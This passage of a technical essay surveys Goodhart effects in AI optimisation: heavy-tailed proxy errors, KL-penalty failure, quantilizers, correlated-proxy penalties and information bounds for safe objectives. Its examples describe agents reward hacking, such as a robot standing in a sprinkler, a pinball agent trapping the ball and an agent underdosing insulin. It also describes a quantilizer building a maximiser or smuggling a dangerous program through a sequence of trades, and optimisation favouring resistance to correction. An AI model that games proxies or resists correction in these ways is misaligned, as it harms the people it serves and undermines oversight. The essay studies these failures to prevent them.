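With c = 0, this gives the earlier results of m/2 and m/10. This case is benign, since the true value keeps rising with the score even as the correlation among top scorers fades. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between true value and error doesn't change this when both have light tails, but they assume that true values vary more than errors do. Without that assumption, the expected true value can fall as the score rises. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, for example, it is −m/6. A designer would probably notice such a proxy, because it is negatively correlated with true value from the start.

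The heavy-tailed example is harder to detect by looking at tails alone. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and in one version the probability that the error exceeds x, for x of at least 1, is exp(−V(x² − 1)), where V is the option's true value. Options with a low true value therefore tend to have large errors. Among options that score above m, the expected true value eventually falls as 1/m². For scores above 20 it is about 0.0025, compared with an average of 1 across all options, so this is the strong form.

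A lighter tail on the error makes this example worse. If the overall probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³ instead of 1/x², the expected true value eventually falls as 1/m³. A very large error is then even stronger evidence that the option is worthless.

Errors that depend on an option's true value can worsen the results of selection even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues proved that if errors are normally distributed but vary most among low-value options, strict enough selection does worse on average than random choice. In one simulation where this happened, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

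### The argument for a limit on general-purpose AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results to argue that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Training never produces exactly the system that its objective specifies, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and developers stop before reaching the optimum. The objective also never captures everything the developers want, so the trained system is certain to differ somewhat from what they want.

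Maier and colleagues argue that avoiding the strong form requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the true value. They think this is unlikely for a system meant to satisfy complex human preferences, because the objective leaves open many directions in which the discrepancy can grow. This makes the strong form a plausible default, and nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They propose stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They expect optimisation to also favour resistance to correction in systems that act on their own, which could make the failure irreversible.

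The argument holds only if errors tend to be larger for worse outcomes. The certainty of some error does very little to support it. The foundation's scores remained useful even when their error variance was nine times that of the true values. A thinner tail is not strictly necessary for the benign form, because two independent normal curves with equal variance also produce it. Independent heavy-tailed errors would return a system to the average of its unselected behaviour, which may be disappointing but is far from the worst outcome.

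Such errors can occur when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 candidate recommendation algorithms and scored each with a test that underestimated how far users' stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the algorithm with the highest test score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available. The simulation shows how this failure could happen in a model built to explore it, but does not estimate how often it happens in real systems.

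The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal curve, so having many open directions would favour the benign form but does not guarantee it. The normal approximation is least accurate for extreme errors, where strict selection operates, and it fails if a few directions can produce enormous errors on their own.

Maier and colleagues have a stronger case about the breaking point. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect until the agent chooses among roughly 1/δ options. A developer who can check outcomes can still find a breaking point within the range already tested. The argument for a precautionary limit is therefore strongest where nobody can check outcomes reliably, but that is also where it gives the least guidance on where to set the limit.

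### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope this keeps the language model close to outputs on which the reward is accurate.

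Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite average, some policy achieves an average reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. It does so by making extremely high rewards slightly less rare. If a policy raises the probability of an event from q to p and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is

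p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Applying this to the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table gives the following costs:

| Size of error the policy seeks | How often it produces such an error | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The more extreme the error, the less often the policy has to produce it for the same gain. The error's original rarity affects the KL divergence only through a logarithm, which for heavy tails grows too slowly to offset the lower frequency. With standard normal errors, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats.

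In the second row, the policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes as long as true values are not themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this result *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the base model provides. The proof also applies to language models because their reward depends only on the finished text.

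They also proved that if values and errors are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. This result also requires independence. In their counterexample, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and errors are normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The scores are right on average at every true value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options.

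The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training with the usual penalty. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case but can create a new error if the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

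Another option is to change the measure of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities. Between the two policies in the table, it rises from about 13 to 20 nats while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, it also kept the reward closer to the true objective than a KL penalty did. A finite reward alone does not guarantee that any of the gain in reward is a gain in true value.

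### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. When they searched for strings that Starling would overrate, they found only modest rewards, on text that Llama would almost never write. A model that produced the best such string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

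Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues could not measure the errors directly. Their theorem for light-tailed errors implies that more optimisation should keep improving true quality. But other researchers have measured true quality falling as language models optimise a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation for this conflict is that errors depend on true value.

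Later measurements point the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, this is enough to make selection harmful eventually. The highest score among n answers is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the wrong answers catch up at about

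n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose the means are 1 apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, they catch up at about 270,000 answers. If it is 1.4, they catch up at about 23.

Gui and colleagues tested ordinary levels of selection, using the scores of 13 reward models on five tasks to choose the best of up to 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. For three others, including a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, choosing by score was worse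 from the start than choosing at random, with losses of 8 to 17 points.

They then used half the data to set a limit on how many answers each reward model should choose from, and the other half to test it. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32. Setting the limit requires answers that people or programs have already marked as right or wrong, and it guarantees nothing about choosing from more than 32.

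## Limiting optimisation when the cost function is unknown

A designer who can't check outcomes can't set a limit on selection the way Gui and colleagues did. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent for this situation. Its guarantee also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by the agent's objective, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that a person might ever take.

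Here is what a quantilizer does with the four traffic plans, using the engineers' habits as the base distribution:

| q | Chance of closing the ramps | Expected highway speed (km/h) | Expected delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 55 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 65 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 73 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 76 | 17.6 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100 | 40.0 |

### The cost bound

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action inside the top fraction has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and an action outside it has Q(a) = 0. An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. So for every action,

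Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now take any cost function c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The proof never uses the values of c, so the designer doesn't have to know them.

For the traffic controller, let the cost be any delay beyond the 20 minutes that people face if all ramps stay open. Closing the ramps has a cost of 20 minutes, and the other plans have none. The engineers closed them 2% of the time, so their expected cost was 0.4 minutes. With q = 0.5, the bound is 0.8 minutes, and the quantilizer's expected cost equals it because the harmful plan also has the highest score. If closing the ramps had produced the slowest highway, this quantilizer would never have closed them.

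Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee scores higher on the agent's objective. Suppose a policy P keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a and 0 to the rest, so P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q. This limit applies to every action, so a policy scores highest by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer assigns probabilities in this way. Another policy with the same guarantee may still have a higher true value.

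### Selection measured in bits

Taking the top half of the base distribution uses one bit of selection, and taking the top 2^−n uses n bits. Each further bit doubles the bound on cost. Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous:

| Bits of selection | Fraction kept | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3.3% |
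| 17 | 1 in 131,072 | 13% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a big heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely to be safe even if the person can't tell which apple is rotten. The essay also warns that reducing q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, a designer who moved from 0 to 10 bits and saw only better results would have learned almost nothing about what happens at 20 bits.

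### Best of N, and a charge for information

Drawing N actions and keeping the best has a similar guarantee. The chance that an action appears among N draws is at most N times its base probability, so the expected cost is at most N times the base cost. Keeping the best of ten therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it scores lower on the agent's objective. If no two actions tie, the best of ten ranks at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. About 35% of the time, none of the ten draws is in the top tenth.

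Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, arrived at a third kind of limited optimiser for a different reason. They wanted to model agents that can't afford to examine every option. Their agent starts with a prior distribution Q, which is a base distribution, and chooses a new distribution P to maximise

expected utility − (1/α) × KL divergence of P from Q.

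The number α sets how much utility the agent demands for each unit of information. The solution is P(x) = Q(x)e^{αU(x)}/Z, where U is the utility and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the solution because the quantity to be maximised equals (1/α) × (ln Z − the KL divergence of P from that solution), which is greatest when the divergence is zero. With α = 0 the agent acts on its prior, and as α grows it approaches a perfect maximiser.

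An agent can draw from this distribution without computing Z. It draws an action from the prior, accepts it with probability e^{α(U(x) − U*)}, where U* is the highest possible utility, and otherwise draws again. On average this takes e^{αU*}/Z draws. This number is also the largest factor by which the agent raises the probability of any action, so it bounds the cost. A quantilizer that draws until it gets an action in the top fraction q needs 1/q draws on average. In all three methods, the cost bound equals the expected number of actions the agent examines. Ortega and colleagues measure the difficulty of a decision by the logarithm of this number.

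A policy with a small KL divergence can still have a large cost bound. Under the information charge with α = 0.05 per km/h, the traffic controller's expected highway speed is about 65 km/h, the same as for the quantilizer with q = 0.5. Its KL divergence is lower, at 0.4 bits instead of 1, but it closes the ramps 15% of the time instead of 4%, and the expected delay is 17.5 minutes instead of 11.9. As in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues studied, making a rare action much more likely adds little to the KL divergence.

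### Maximising over short strategies

In a forum post from 16 November 2021, listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* index, itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimiser that can output only a limited number of bits, and is therefore a failure.

The argument assumes that the base distribution consists of random computer programs, each describing a strategy. Coin flips pick the bits of a program one by one, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so a particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n. Several programs may describe the same strategy, so a strategy that some n-bit program describes has probability at least 2^−n. If its cost is c, it contributes at least c × 2^−n to the expected cost under the base distribution. Its cost is therefore at most 2^n times that expected cost, which is the bound for a quantilizer that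 takes the top 2^−n of the base distribution.

The two agents also reach similar scores. The best n-bit strategy makes up at least 2^−n of the prior, so every strategy in the quantilizer's top 2^−n scores at least as well. Conversely, a short program can use a pseudo-random number generator to list strategies as if drawing them from the prior. About one in 2^n of these is in the top 2^−n, so one should appear within a few multiples of 2^n places. Specifying its position takes about n bits, and the listing program adds a constant number. An optimiser with n bits plus this constant can therefore specify a strategy that the quantilizer might have drawn.

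According to itaibn0, MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and decided this was not good enough. If quantilizing amounts to the same thing, it shouldn't satisfy them either.

The mathematics seems right, but a designer who can use only ten bits cannot ignore the constant in "up to a constant". Each extra bit doubles the cost bound, so if the listing program takes 100 bits, the bound grows by a factor of 2^100.

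Commenters on the post replied that the argument depends on its choice of base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need a tiny q to be useful. But if people steering the robot with a joystick made coffee half the time, a quantilizer that takes the top quarter of their attempts would always succeed. One commenter compared this to an imitator of humans whose random seed a superintelligence picks using two bits. Those two bits can make any human action at most four times as likely.

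The equivalence is therefore a reason against quantilizing over random programs, where any useful strategy takes many bits to describe. With a human base distribution, we can use it to estimate how much a quantilizer will help. Ten bits are enough to find plans that a person would come up with at least once in about a thousand tries. If people would come up with a cure for a disease once in 2^40 tries, a quantilizer needs 40 bits to choose it reliably, and the bound then protects only against disasters that are much rarer than that.

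### Where the base distribution comes from

A uniform base distribution is no safer than random programs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules for a tendency to seek power, including quantilizing over a uniform distribution. If most possible outcomes require the agent to keep power, most outcomes in the top fraction usually will too.

A designer who wants an agent to draw on human actions has to learn their distribution from examples. The bound then applies to the learned model, including its errors. If people do something disastrous once in a million tries but the model does it once in a thousand, ten bits of selection are enough to remove the guarantee.

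Another difficulty is that ordinary actions can have very large effects, both good and bad. Someone who leaves home a minute later may prevent one accident and cause another. Taylor worries that ordinary behaviour may have a high expected cost that is offset by an equally high expected benefit. A quantilizer could multiply that cost by up to 1/q and lose the benefit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this ruins the guarantee. He splits true value into the agent's objective and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k across human demonstrations. The best strategy in the worst case depends on how far the hidden part can go:

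| Hidden part of the value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be very bad, but good only up to a limit | Quantilizing |
| Can be very good, but bad only down to a limit | Either maximising or imitating |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating |

Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10. The average is zero, but if the costly half happens to score higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always loses 10. If the benefits can be arbitrarily large, the possible loss can be too.

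In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey also criticises the common practice of adding a reward for imitation to the agent's objective and maximising the sum, because such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action. If the range of actions is continuous, each action has a base probability of zero, so nothing limits the hidden harm. Ortega's agent avoids this because its penalty applies to the whole distribution and makes it randomise.

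The guarantee also has to hold when an agent builds other agents. MIRI notes that an agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get such a result. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do so if its base distribution gives delegating to a maximiser very low probability. But engineers write optimising programs every day, so a base distribution that models engineers would give this action a fair amount of probability. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates a successor.

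### Repeated choices

A quantilizer that makes two separate choices, each time sampling from the top eighth of its options, can make a particular pair of actions up to 64 times as likely as in the base distribution. If it ranked whole pairs and sampled from the top eighth, the factor would be at most 8.

If harms add up over the choices, the total expected cost is still at most 1/q times the base cost, so the difference matters only when harm comes from a combination of choices. Taylor imagines an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with both actions equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program this way without making any single trade more than twice as likely as it is in the base distribution.

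An agent that picks from the top half of its options every day uses one bit of optimisation a day. After 20 days it has used 20 bits, and a combination of choices that people would make once in a million tries may have become certain.

A designer can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, so that one value of q covers everything the agent does. The bits of optimisation are then spread over the agent's whole run. A controller with 10 bits for a month has about a third of a bit per day, which leaves it close to imitating people. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy studied the easier case where costs add up over time, and found an algorithm that computes the best such policy in polynomial time for a known environment with finitely many states. The policy's safety depends on the assumption that costs add up.

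### Setting q

If the hidden part of the value is never positive, Carey's result says that a quantilizer's true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. A smaller q raises the score and also raises the possible hidden loss. Say that scores in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

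which is highest at q = √(2k), as long as this is not above 1.

Suppose one base action in a million causes a hidden loss of 5,000 points, so that k = 0.005. The best q is then 0.1, which guarantees a value of 0.9, compared with 0.495 for imitation. If the loss is 500,000 points instead, k is 0.5 and the best q is 1, which means the designer should only imitate.

To use this formula, the designer needs to know how much hidden harm people's ordinary behaviour causes on average, but not which actions are harmful. Past records can help with estimating common harms, but they are much less useful for one-in-a-million disasters, which may account for most of k. Under some assumptions, some intermediate optimisation pressure is provably better than none, but the proof doesn't show which value of q to pick. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizing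 to rewards that may be false, leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

### Quantilizing over human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where maximising the given score leads to bad behaviour. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the ordinary game score, but the true objective subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

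He collected 901 human demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by score and trained a neural network to imitate a top fraction of them. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the score.

The maximisers got high scores but poor true results in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than the maximisers. In Hopper, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% did much better than plain imitation, while those that kept more did not substantially improve on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

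Of the three tasks, the theory guarantees quantilizers' performance only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the value can't be positive there. The theory also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the top fraction. In practice a network had to learn that fraction from examples, and 1% of the Video Pinball demonstrations is about four games. Some of the disappointing results may come from a lack of data rather than from quantilizing itself. At most, the experiment supports using quantilizers instead of maximisers when the score is known to be bad.

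### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also limits how far an agent may move from a base policy, but it assumes that the proxy is *r-correlated*, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The two may differ by any amount elsewhere. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. In the traffic example, highway speed has a correlation of 0.27 with short delays under the engineers' habits. Maximising it is reward hacking, because the resulting controller does worse than one that imitates the engineers.

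Laidlaw and colleagues' bound measures distance with the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. This is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy, minus 1. For a quantilizer, it equals 1/q − 1 if the top fraction doesn't split an action. When an agent takes many steps, they apply this divergence to the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action in each situation.

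To derive the bound, express the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call them p and t. Since their correlation is r, we can write

p = r × t + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is an error that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with t. A new policy can raise the average of e to at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting this largest possible error and dividing by r gives

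average t ≥ (1/r) × (average p − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is certainly better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the bound by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They obtain

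average t ≥ r × average p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (average p)²).

The last term is smaller because the known rise in the proxy already accounts for part of the agent's movement away from the base policy, and only the remaining movement can produce unexpected harm.

The table applies both bounds to the traffic controller. The first policy changes each plan's probability in proportion to how far its speed is above or below average.

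| Policy | χ² | Actual change in delay (minutes) | Laidlaw's guarantee | Liu's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional change | 1 | −1.5 | falls by at least 0.8 | falls by at least 1.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 1 | −4.0 | rises by at most 2.3 | rises by at most 1.5 |
| Always close the ramps | 49 | +24.0 | rises by at most 63 | rises by at most 27 |

The quantilizer does better in this case, but only the proportional change is guaranteed to help. To get that guarantee, the designer has to know r, which means knowing something about the true reward. The guarantees are also measured in standard deviations of the true reward. A rare disaster in the base distribution makes the standard deviation larger, so a guaranteed limit of one standard deviation may allow a great deal of harm.

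Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** Self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is low total commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The proxy puts the cost of insulin first, and the true reward is the patients' health.
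- **Language model:** A small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a grid, but can also raise the proxy by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers being better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
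|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

In all five environments, unrestricted training on the proxy did worse than the base policy, while the χ² penalty did better than both the base policy and the usual KL penalty. In the traffic and glucose environments, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic environment it achieved only about 11%.

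The glucose results show why a penalty should cover the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. An agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that each action looks normal, and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when an agent takes many steps, almost no type of penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. The distinction between situations and actions disappears for the language model, because they treat each response as a single action.

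These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. They also found that agents trained with the original method sometimes reached situations the base policy never visits, where the bound guarantees nothing. The method estimates how far the agent has moved from the base policy using a second neural network, the *discriminator*, which had received too little training to detect this. Training it more reduced the problem considerably.

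Liu and colleagues then trained agents against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation. These agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the earlier method, and they stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case improvement is partly expected, since the agents were trained for it. In another test, the team drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic environments. Over a wide range of correlations, their main method had the highest average reward and the least variation.

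A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which features are easiest to exploit. But its advantage shrank when the true reward included features that were missing in training, so it helps less with costs that nobody has listed.

Both versions require choosing r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r yet. If the real correlation is lower than the assumed one, the true reward may be worse than the worst case the agent prepared for.

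## How many bits it takes to specify a safe objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information a designer must give an agent, rather than assuming that a proxy correlates with the true reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knows its world and maximises its objective without restraint does worse than a useless agent unless the objective contains a great deal of information about what people want.

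### A wedding on an unknown date

Suppose a couple asks a planner to book their wedding venue, but has to send the instructions before anyone knows the date. Each venue is free on only one of the possible dates. On every date, 101 venues are free, and exactly one suits the couple. The planner uses the instructions to score every venue, then learns the date and books the free venue with the highest score.

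In the formal model, the venue is the *outcome*. The true reward, r\*, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. In this example, a suitable venue gets 1 and any other gets 0. The planner's scores are the proxy, r̂. The environment determines which outcome each policy leads to. The agent knows the environment when it acts, but the designer doesn't, so the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward already provides.

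Both rewards depend only on outcomes, so they are *consequentialist*. A *deontological* objective scores the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues focus on consequentialist objectives because these let a designer ask for something nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer.

Fixed-length instructions must be at least as long, in bits, as the mutual information between r\* and r̂. If the length can vary with the content, the average can be slightly shorter, but by at most about 23 bits for a requirement of 2.3 million bits.

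### Useless agents and dangerous ones

The planner books through one of 250 agencies available on any date. Of these, 150 would book the suitable venue, and the other 100 would each book a different unsuitable one. A planner who knows nothing about the agencies or the couple and picks an agency at random gets the suitable venue 60% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues call the best that such an uninformed policy can achieve the *contemporary value*. They think of it as the value of the designer's situation before any AI is in use. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.

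Suppose a planner knows exactly which agency books which venue, but the planner's scores have nothing to do with the couple's wishes. The planner books the highest-scoring of the 101 free venues, and that venue suits the couple about 1% of the time. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimising an uninformed objective. In the robot example, such optimisation would mean a superintelligent machine rearranging the world to satisfy a random function of its camera images.

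The knowledgeable planner does worse because most agencies book places that suit their customers, and a planner who picks an agency blindly benefits from that. A planner who chooses by venue loses this benefit and gains nothing unless the scores are informative.

In this model, a *catastrophe* is an expected true reward below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines. The threshold can be close to the contemporary value, so a catastrophe may be only slightly worse than doing nothing. The word fits because the theorem assumes that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it. The robot example makes this assumption plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

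The theorem also does not deal with extinction in particular. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulated an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the law is true. They list conditions that a model must meet to be informative about arguments for the law, and conclude that such a model might be too complex to analyse formally.

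### The theorem

Let s be the safety threshold. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. The added half standard deviation allows for negative rewards, so the wedding example doesn't need it. The *expected attainability* of an outcome is the probability that an agent who knows the environment and tries to bring the outcome about will succeed, averaged over possible environments. Let a be the highest expected attainability of any outcome.

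Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what is attainable says nothing about what is valuable. Any proxy that achieves an expected true reward of at least s must then satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(s ‖ b) / a,

where I is mutual information and D(s ‖ b) is the KL divergence, in bits, from a coin that lands heads with probability b to one that lands heads with probability s. In words, the designer needs a few bits to make one choice safe enough, multiplied by the number of choices the designer has to prepare for.

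The wedding example closely follows a special case that Marklund and colleagues use to explain the result. Suppose there are ten possible dates and the couple wants at least a 50% chance of a suitable venue.

The scores give one favourite venue for each date, so the couple's instructions amount to ten recommendations. Without any information, each recommendation has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Raising that chance to one in two takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 1/101), or 2.3 bits, of information about the venues free on that date. Knowing the best venue for one date doesn't help identify the best venue for another, so the bits add up, and the couple has to send at least 23.

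Concentrating on some of the dates doesn't save bits. Naming the right venue with certainty takes 6.7 bits, so doing that for half the dates and ignoring the rest averages 3.3 bits per date, for almost the same chance of success. The instructions that use the fewest bits spread the uncertainty evenly across the dates. If they name the right venue half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, they carry exactly the minimum.

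Here a venue is free on one date in ten, so its attainability is one in ten. The general proof uses the same idea. On average, no outcome can account for more than a share a of the agent's results, so the results must be spread over at least 1/a outcomes. The proxy must therefore be informative about that many outcomes.

An objective can contain far more bits than the theorem's minimum and still be disastrous. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible states, one of which is a crash. A proxy can be right about the other three states and still give the crash the top score. With twenty switches, the same mistake affects only about one state in a million. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic while being wrong about just one state. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can disagree with people's values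 arbitrarily rarely, because its score can have a narrow spike at the worst state.

These are also only existence results, and Cross and colleagues add that such a proxy isn't particularly natural. Marklund and colleagues instead claim that, under their assumptions, every way of producing a proxy with too few bits fails on average.

### At what point the requirement becomes prohibitive

With a threshold of 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. The table shows what this implies if people supply the information by answering comparison questions, and if each answer costs ten cents and conveys one bit, the most a two-way choice can convey.

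| Highest expected attainability | Bits needed, at least | As a file | Cost of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 290 bytes | $230 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes | $230,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 290 megabytes | $230 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 290 gigabytes | $230 billion |

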